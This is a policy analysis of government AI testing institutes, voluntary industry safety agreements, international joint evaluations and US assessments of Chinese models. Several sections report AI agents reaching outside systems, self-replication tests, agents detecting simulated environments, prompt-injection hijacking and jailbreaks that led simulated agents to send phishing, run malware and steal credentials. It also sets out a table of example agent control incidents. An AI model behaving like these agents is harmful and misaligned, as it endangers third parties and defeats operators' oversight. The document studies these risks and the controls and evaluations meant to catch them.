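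Companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. Some confidentiality is justified because an unreleased model is a trade secret and attackers could use an unrepaired flaw. These reasons no longer apply once the model is on sale and the company has fixed the flaws, so the center could then publish at least a summary. It published far more than that about OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

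The secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the center passes findings between companies. NIST said that the agreements support information-sharing, but did not explain whether a company ever learns of a weakness that testers found in a rival's model. It mainly described companies giving information to the government. The best argument for a neutral convener therefore has little public evidence to support it so far.

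The center has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for analyzing data without exposing it. Such software might one day let a tester run secret questions on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material. This would help protect questions that pass through a developer's servers.

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on November 18, 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models.

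### From guidelines to incident plans

A testing agreement covers one company, but anyone can follow published guidance, some of which NIST releases in its AI 800 series. AI 800-3 argues that test results are more reliable when evaluators state which statistical model they used to analyze them. AISI's HiBayES software is built around the same idea. AI 800-4 draws on workshops and published research to describe how organizations monitor AI systems after release and what makes this difficult. NIST also runs a consortium with six task groups on AI measurement and evaluation.

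These documents are mostly about method. A more practical one came out in October 2026, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and AISI had all disclosed tests in which AI models reached outside systems. The US center wrote NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. It is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Its ten voluntary practices follow the course of an incident:

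| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get staff and the organization ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check that the monitors work and protect them. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyze evidence. 6. Stop the activity. |
| Recover | 7. Strengthen containment before restarting the agents. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Inform the public. |

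For technical controls, an organization should give agents only the access they need, tell them clearly what is out of bounds, and limit their network connections to an approved list where possible. It should also block unintended channels that agents could use to coordinate, and assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. AISI's July evaluation lacked several of these controls. To prepare its staff, an organization should run drills, give outsiders a way to report incidents, and work with independent auditors.

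The three agencies also proposed definitions. An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that no one instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. These examples show how the definitions work:

| Event | Control incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
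| An agent breaks into a company's server that is not part of its task. | Yes | It is also a cybersecurity incident. |
| An agent makes payments that no one authorized. | Yes | No computer system has to be attacked. |
| An agent follows malicious instructions hidden on a web page. | No | An outsider instructed it. |
| An agent collects passwords for a system outside its task, but staff stop it before it uses them. | Probably a near-miss | The risk was foreseeable, but the agent had not yet done anything significant. |

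Shared definitions would make companies' reports easier to compare. Without them, one company might count only attacks on outsiders while another also counted every attempt to get around an internal restriction, and the second would look worse because its count was more thorough.

The definitions leave room for judgment, especially in the word "significant". The agencies advise organizations to score the severity of their incidents but list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now two companies could rate the same event differently. Notifying the government is voluntary. However, the agencies tied many of the steps to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so a security department that already uses the framework can add them to its existing routine.

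### Measuring how much a model helps

In November 2026, the US center addressed a harder measurement problem in a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much a model adds to a person's own ability, and a common way to measure it is to compare how people do on the same task with and without the model's help.

Suppose 40 people try a laboratory task with a search engine and eight succeed, while 14 of another 40 succeed when they also have the model. The uplift is

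35% − 20% = 15 percentage points,

and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 40 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 40) ≈ 19 percentage points.

The true effect could therefore be anywhere from −4 to 34 points. A company could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant uplift, even though the model might be very helpful to an attacker. With four times as many participants (160 in each group) and the same success rates, the range would narrow to about 5 to 25 points.

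The measured uplift also depends on the comparison group. If only 10% of people succeed without a search engine, the same model gives an uplift of 25 points over them and 15 points over people who have one. Both figures are correct, but if each company chooses its own comparison group, officials can't compare the results, and each company will be tempted to choose the group that makes its model look safer. Setting a common comparison group is a good task for a public body because it doesn't sell models.

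### AISI's paper on best practice

AISI took a less prescriptive approach in its paper of October 12, 2026. It wrote that rapid progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks were appearing earlier, while companies were still developing their models. But both institutes' agreements with companies focus on tests shortly before release, when an agent may already have caused trouble inside the company that built it.

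AISI set out which technical practices it thought developers needed most urgently and how it hoped to work on them with companies and others. The results could later inform formal technical standards. AISI said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", and it has no power to do so. That assurance may make companies more willing to talk openly, but because the practices are voluntary, a company can help write one and then decline to follow it.

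The American incident practices are also voluntary, but they are ready to use. A security team could check its work against them now, whereas the British AISI's paper is largely a plan for developing such practices. The British plan is broader because it covers the development of frontier models in general.

### The White House accord

The companies made a broader promise on September 29, 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of six firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The firms were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Under the accord, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

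1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

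The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. None of this is legally required, but Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord leaves open the possibility of later laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The vice president spoke in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

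The four layers are sensible, and the board committee would give safety staff a way to report problems to people above the managers who want to launch a product. But only the third layer involves someone outside the company, and that could be a private firm the company has hired. The accord assigns none of the layers to the US center. A public institute could still work out what an adequate audit should cover, check the auditors' methods and run the tests that require classified knowledge.

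The accord also covers a different set of companies from the testing agreements:

| Company | Testing agreement announced by the US center, 2024–May 2026 | Signed the accord | Planning the industry standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | No |
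| Nvidia | No | Yes | No |

Meta, for example, promised independent evaluation in September, though it had not been part of the center's announced program. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, so its absence from that program matters less.

Organizations other than safety institutes can also bring companies together. In Britain, the nonprofit Ditchley Foundation drafted ten principles for responsible AI after King Charles III invited stakeholders to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, December 4, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that signed. A king or a president can persuade companies to sign a list of principles, but checking whether they follow it requires technical staff with access to the models.

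### An industry body without a supervisor

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body on July 14, 2026. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American brokerage industry funds and which oversees brokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the July article from the Council on Foreign Relations, AI companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, it would be required before a company could deploy a model in the United States.

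The Trump administration was considering something similar that month. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes plans for an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input. But a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, and the companies went ahead on their own. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with the other two companies.

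Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). How it would enforce the standards is still unclear.

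The plan is modeled on FINRA but lacks government oversight, an essential part of that model. The SEC can intervene if FINRA neglects its duties. No agency could do the same with the new authority, so the companies that founded it would be the main check on it. The companies first wanted a federally overseen body, so they did not set out to avoid supervision, but the result is weaker than what they proposed.

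The government may yet get involved. In October, Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It will consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton supervised FINRA when he chaired the SEC. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen predicts that Clayton will quietly allow the companies to set up their organization, offer voluntary guidance, and consider whether the government needs legal powers over it.

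Public institutes would still have several jobs even if the industry body worked well. Government should run tests that draw on secret knowledge of weapons and any assessment of foreign models that informs national security policy. Someone also has to check whether the industry body's standards are good enough. Nguyen wants the body to give allied institutes such as AISI a forum for feedback, and to work with a national laboratory or federally funded research center on deciding what to measure. He suggests Sandia National Laboratories or Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The US center seems an equally natural choice because it has experience with these companies' models.

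### Capture, or the price of access?

Two days before OpenAI confirmed the plan, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails, and said the dispute was over who writes them and whose interests they protect. He has an interest of his own because he runs a smaller competitor, but the economics support his concern, since larger companies can more easily afford an expensive standard. If testing a model cost $5 million, this would be 0.05% of annual revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 5% for one earning $100 million.

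Funding is another worry. Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need top specialists and a great deal of computing power. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA tries to prevent such conflicts by giving public representatives a majority on its board, although critics worry that these members can gradually develop conflicts too. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would use only money from outside the industry to define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and let companies pay for shared testing equipment. This division is useful because the people who write the definitions have far more opportunity to favor a company than the people who maintain the equipment.

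Companies could also shape the rules by choosing what to measure. Nguyen expects them to focus on whether AI can develop itself, what cyber, biological and chemical abilities it has, and whether people can control it. The institutes also study most of these serious dangers, but a body run by AI companies might pay less attention to leaks of personal information or harm to children. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

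Some people who distrust the companies don't want a government regulator either. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing, and against a regulator controlled by the White House. An agency that answers to the president could go easy on a favored company or punish one that had criticized him. A good standards body would therefore need some protection from both the companies and the president.

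Taxpayers fund the US center, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the industry could still capture it in other ways. The commerce secretary has made it the industry's main point of contact in government, so the same small body builds relationships with the companies, tests their models and develops best practices with them. Its staff also know that they will need access to the companies' next models. No public evidence shows that the center has softened a finding to please a company, but its agreements keep so much confidential that outsiders would probably not know if it had.

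The best defense of these arrangements is that no law yet gives either institute a right to test unreleased models, and waiting for one would have meant learning much less. Without the agreements, the center could have tested only the public version of each model, after launch. It has instead carried out dozens of evaluations, often on versions with fewer safeguards, while models were quickly getting better at hacking.

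This argument is much stronger for access than for standards. An institute has to negotiate with Anthropic to get an unreleased Anthropic model, but it doesn't need Anthropic's consent to decide how large an uplift is dangerous or what an auditor should check. Institutes should consult companies on such questions because companies know their own systems best. Smaller competitors and the people exposed to the risks should also have a say, which a public comment period like the one for the uplift draft allows.

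Voluntary access is also easy to interrupt, as AISI found in September when the White House asked for a delay. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists other gaps that voluntary measures only partly fill, such as independent audits, which companies promised in the accord, and incident reporting, which the American practices include. The committee also found that Britain lacks a power to stop dangerous systems, which no voluntary agreement can supply.

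Until legislators act, the institutes could make capture easier to detect by publishing a few figures about each company every year: how many models it submitted before release, how many of those came in a version with reduced safeguards, how many serious flaws the testers reported, and how many of those flaws the company fixed. None of these numbers would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. The companies would have to agree to this, and the next renegotiation of each agreement would be a good time to ask.

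## From research to policy: joint reports and joint tests by governments

A minister who learns that a model solved 66.7% of expert hacking puzzles can't easily use that number without an explanation of what it measures, whether it is rising and how far to trust it. The UK institute provides some of this explanation by helping to run an international summary of the science and by publishing its own report on trends. It also belongs to a network of ten institutes and government offices that test models together and compare methods.

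### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) on February 3, 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the assessment. AISI and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat.

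More than 30 people write the report, and they work in stages:

1. The writers send early drafts to outside specialists.
2. They send a combined draft to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society organizations.
3. They consider the comments and adopt those they find appropriate. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text.

Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated the members of the panel. China is one of those countries, but the United States is not, although many American researchers worked on the report and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed it. The nominees give only technical feedback, so a government can point out an error but cannot veto a finding. Governments have more power over the UN's climate reports, whose summaries for policymakers they approve line by line.

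The report describes disagreements in the text itself. On jobs, for example, some economists expect new work to offset the losses, while others think automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. The summary does not give the number of economists who hold each view.

Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. This probably helps governments with very different AI laws to support the same report, since a country can accept a finding about cyberattacks without committing itself to new rules. But officials still have to decide for themselves whether to act before the evidence is firm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

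The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable models. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly because a new UN scientific panel covers AI's broader impacts. It added forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the OECD for progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. The scenarios are useful to officials because they show how uncertain the writers were, which a single forecast would have hidden. Each section now lists gaps in the evidence.

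The report summarizes existing research, so it doesn't depend on companies giving access to unreleased models. However, it goes out of date quickly. It covers evidence published before December 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The team publishes short updates between editions, such as the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) in November 2025.

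### Two years of British test results

For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. On December 18, 2025, it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combines results from more than 30 models that the companies had supplied, some before release. AISI did not name the models because it wanted to show general trends rather than compare developers, and it withheld details of its most dangerous tests.

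The report has some striking figures, but each needs a qualification:

| Finding | Qualification |
|---|---|
| Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. | The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, and odds are not the same as probability. |
| One model's safeguards took about 40 times as much expert effort to break as those of a model released six months earlier. | This compares two models on biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. AISI broke the safeguards of every system it tested. |
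| Success on tests of self-replication rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. | These were simplified versions of 11 tasks that a model would need to copy itself across the internet. |
| The length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles about every eight months. | This is for tasks that a model completes half the time. |

The first finding is especially easy to misread because 4.7 is a ratio of odds, not of success rates. If 20% of the people with only the internet wrote a feasible protocol, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, or a success rate of 54%. The group with AI would therefore succeed 2.7 times as often.

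Officials can also get different answers to what seems like the same question. AISI reported in December that the best models could complete software tasks that take a human expert over an hour, with a success rate of just over 40%. Two months later, Bengio and colleagues gave a figure of about half an hour, which is consistent with AISI's because it was for completing some programming tasks reliably.

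The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since improved on one of the report's weaker estimates. In December, AISI used outside data to estimate how far freely available models lagged behind the best closed ones, and got four months from one set of tests and eight from another. The lag matters for security policy because it suggests how long defenders have before criminals can download a model with a dangerous new ability. In July 2026, AISI published its own measurements for hacking, which put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

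### How scores become a doubling time

The claim about cyber tasks began as a set of pass and fail marks. AISI turned them into a trend in four steps:

1. It estimated how long each task in its test suite would take a human expert.
2. It had each model attempt each task ten times. A model that succeeded three times got a success rate of 30% for that task.
3. From these rates, it estimated each model's time horizon, in this case the length of task that the model would complete half the time.
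4. It fitted a curve of steady exponential growth through the time horizons of the best models at each date.

The doubling time between two points on such a curve is

doubling time = months elapsed ÷ log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon).

AISI gave eight months as an "estimated upper bound" on the horizon's doubling time, so the true pace could have been faster. It reported that the horizon was less than ten minutes in early 2023 and more than an hour by mid-2025, about 30 months later. A rise from exactly 10 minutes to 60 would give a doubling time of about 12 months (30 ÷ 2.58), while a rise from 6 minutes to 80 would give eight months.

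AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months was for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Few models determine this trend, so AISI checked whether any one of them was responsible for it. Leaving out a single model moved the estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested models with the help of ten professional security experts and got 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These estimates are fairly close, but the differences add up over a year:

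| Source | Doubling time | Growth in one year at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months (4.1 to 5.0) | 5.9 times (5.3 to 7.6) |
| British ministers, April 2026 | 4 months | 8 times |

### What ministers did with the trend

The last figure in the table comes from an open letter to business leaders by Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, sent the letter on April 15, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They told businesses that, according to AISI, "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every eight months previously.

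They did not explain how they arrived at four months, and 4.7 months would round to five. They may have used a newer estimate, because Mythos Preview did much better than the February trend predicted. But AISI wrote in May that it was still unclear whether the newest models had started a faster trend.

Kendall and Jarvis also referred to "capabilities" in general, although AISI's claim was about the length of certain cyber tasks. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resembled those in its test suite and the model could use no more than 2.5 million tokens. If a later model reached 32 minutes, it would not necessarily be twice as good at finding flaws in well-defended systems, let alone at tasks unrelated to hacking. Computer Weekly repeated the broader claim and attributed it to AISI.

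AISI had warned in December that its report "should not be read as a forecast". The ministers nevertheless called the trajectory "clear" and told businesses to plan for rapid increases over the next year. I don't blame them much, because a trend is of little use for planning unless it is some guide to the future.

The advice didn't depend on the exact figure. Kendall and Jarvis asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, get a basic security certificate and sign up for the NCSC's free warning service. They acknowledged that they would recommend the same measures against ordinary attacks, and the measures make sense whether the doubling time is four months or eight. A simplified finding could mislead more seriously in a decision about timing. If a hospital had to replace its old computers before AI's time horizon grew eightfold, it would have 12 months at the faster pace and 24 at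 the slower one.

The letter is the clearest documented case of ministers using AISI's trend. AISI's tests also gave them an independent check on Anthropic's claims about its own model. However, the letter is weak evidence that the trend changed policy. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the ministers mentioned, was already going through Parliament. In a separate letter to the Financial Times, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, urged organizations to raise their security standards, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). AISI says it works with the NCSC and other bodies that advise businesses, but it has not identified any advice that changed because of the trend.

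### The international network and its joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Before the meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged the members to seek agreement on safety practices, especially the safety frameworks that AI companies had promised to publish, and to decide what information to share.

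The network has focused more narrowly on how to test models. In December 2025, its members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out "safety". CAISI, the US center, hosted the meeting and said two months later that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

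Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have run three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, which tested one model. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes it as a "proof-of-concept". The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, in July 2025, tested agents. The US center did not take part in the third, although the testers used its version of the Cybench hacking tasks. The center later assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together with AISI.

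*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the third exercise. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers prepared 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools in English, then translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They tested a large closed model (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B). Two other models judged whether each agent had acted safely, but the scores came from separate judgments by people who knew the language.

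The agents did badly, with Model A acting safely in about 33% to 57% of tasks and Model B in 14% to 35%, depending on the language. In the earlier exercise on conversations, the best results reached 99%, although the models and tasks were different. The agents were slightly safer in English on average, but this did not hold for both models or for every kind of task.

An overall pass rate combines situations in which "safe" means different things. The results for Hindi show why this matters:

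| Situation | Safe behavior | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful. | Refuse | 41% | 31% |
| The user's request is harmless, but a file or web page contains a malicious instruction. | Do the task and ignore the instruction | 61% | 11% |
| The request is harmless but unclear or unintentionally risky. | Do it safely or ask for clarification | 56% | 32% |
| All tasks | | 48% | 26% |

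An official worried about criminals using agents would look at the first row, where the models are fairly close. A ministry choosing an agent to handle its email would care more about the second row, where Model B failed almost nine times out of ten. The bottom row is not very useful for either purpose, and Seah and colleagues recommend reporting each situation separately.

A better score did not always mean a safer model. Model B leaked sensitive information less often in Farsi than in English, and its pass rate was 8 points higher in Farsi. When the Canadian team read the records, it concluded that the model was worse at using tools in Farsi and often failed to finish the harmful task. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

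The numbers are also imprecise. The testers ran each combination of model and language once on 156 tasks, so a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Translation errors broke some tools, and some agents detected that their environment was simulated. Seah and colleagues therefore treated the safety results as indicative and focused more on what they learned about testing.

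One lesson was that models were poor judges of agents. On average, their ratings differed from human ratings on about 23% and 28% of the tasks, and in most languages they were too lenient. One task told an agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. An institute that relied on automated judges alone would usually have overstated the agents' safety.

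For the cybersecurity part, AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia varied the settings of two open models, Models E and F, on 119 hacking tasks. The choice of test affected the success rate far more than changing the instructions or removing a tool. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference, but AISI reported in March 2026 that newer models continued to benefit from much larger token limits. The testers had warned that this might happen, and their advice to set the limit beyond the point where extra tokens stop helping still holds.

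The summaries of this part of the exercise contain an error. One of the settings was temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. In the detailed results, a higher temperature made Model E worse and had little effect on Model F. The list of key findings in the same document swaps the two models, and so does the web summary, AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The mistake did little harm because the models were anonymous and the advice was to tune the settings for each model. If the models had been named, a buyer who read only the summary could have configured the wrong one.

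### What the institutes agree on

In February 2026, the network published eight points of agreement in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed that, among other things, evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check the quality of their results, and consider different languages and cultures. They also agreed that evaluators should make their main findings understandable to policymakers and report each evaluation separately.

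The members had not agreed whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm. They were also undecided on what to prioritize, what to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test complete AI systems instead of just the models inside them.

The network, which now uses the acronym NAAIMES, met again in Seoul in July 2026, around the time it finished its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic scoring. It tells them to check automated judges against human judgments, keep full records of each run, report uncertainty and look for signs of cheating.

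Evaluators commonly adjust instructions until a model performs well, which can inflate the result if they use the same questions for the final score. NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustments and saving 20% to 30% for the final test. This makes the final score less precise, especially when a test is short. If about 50 of 200 questions remain, a score of 75% would have a margin of error of 12 points instead of 6. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions usually matters more.

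The document does not cover tests of agents or safeguards, or studies of how much AI helps people cause harm. It also leaves out how to interpret results, which officials need most. Governments can probably agree on record-keeping much more easily than on how high a score should worry them. The network plans to work on agents next.

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes papers that three members published on the open questions. Singapore proposed testing complete systems in realistic settings, with a mix of automated and human scoring. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except about material such as weapons-related questions and methods for breaking safeguards. France addressed limited resources, advising evaluators to ask first what decision their work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change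 the next step.

### Did any of this change a decision?

Plenty of evidence shows that officials know about these reports. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and its organizers expected the findings to inform discussions at India's AI summit that month, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The Australian government published a summary, *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), on its website. None of this shows that a government did anything differently. The reports' influence is harder to trace because they make no recommendations. A government can publicly accept or reject a recommendation but has no need to respond to a finding.

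The joint exercises have the best evidence of a direct effect, but that effect was on the institutes' own methods. After the second exercise, the testers added a second automated judge and kept the judges' verdicts separate so they would not influence the human reviewers. The later guidance on checking automated judges addresses the same problem that the third exercise measured. These changes affect how governments measure AI rather than what they do about it, though better tests may eventually lead to better policy.

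The institutes can also influence policy without leaving a public record. AISI briefs officials privately, and a warning that persuades a minister to drop a bad idea may never appear in a document. A lack of public evidence is therefore only weak evidence that the reports had no effect, though the institutes can't expect credit for successes that outsiders can't check.

France's advice suggests a way to produce better evidence. Before a test, AISI and the NCSC could write down which result would change their advice to hospitals or power companies, then publish the note afterward. Ministers may dislike being held to it, and some thresholds would have to stay secret because they would reveal to attackers where defenses are weak. Neither objection seems strong enough to rule out this practice for ordinary business advice.

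## Testing foreign rivals: American assessments of Chinese models

Between September 2025 and September 2026, the US center published six assessments of Chinese AI models, one of them jointly with the UK institute. Most required no testing agreement because the developers had released the models' weights (their trained parameters) for anyone to download. This gave the center more freedom than it has with American companies, since these developers could not withhold a model or insist on confidentiality.

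The center has an openly partisan mandate to assess "adversary" systems and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of standards. NIST also has it look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" arising from the use of those systems. A poor result for a Chinese model therefore suits the department that runs the center. This is a good reason to check the work closely, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

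### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the center to evaluate frontier models from China and publish what it found. The first report appeared on September 30, 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones it had built with universities and federal agencies.

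| Subject | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Ability | The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every test, by most in hacking and software engineering. |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 tests. |
| Agent hijacking | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. |
| Jailbreaks | R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. |
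| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. |

The jailbreak result is the hardest to dismiss, because the gap is so wide and R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. In the hijacking tests, which took place in a simulated environment, agents built on R1-0528 sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials.

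For the political finding, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives underlying rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek, and 2% to 3% for the American models. So even DeepSeek's models usually did not repeat the narratives.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in the release that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". A table that CAISI published that December allows a check. These are some of its scores, in percent:

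| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |

Lutnick's description fits the results of the hacking tests but not those of the science and mathematics tests. GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight tests in the full table, but V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of them and gpt-oss, the American open-weight model, on six. Lutnick also called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", but the center had tested models from one Chinese company, so its data were not evidence about models from France or Canada.

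### A more careful series

The next report, on Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was shorter and plainer. The center found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model up to then, though only a modest improvement on V3.1. This time the center asked political questions in four languages, and the model's answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The release had no statement from the commerce secretary, and neither did those on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

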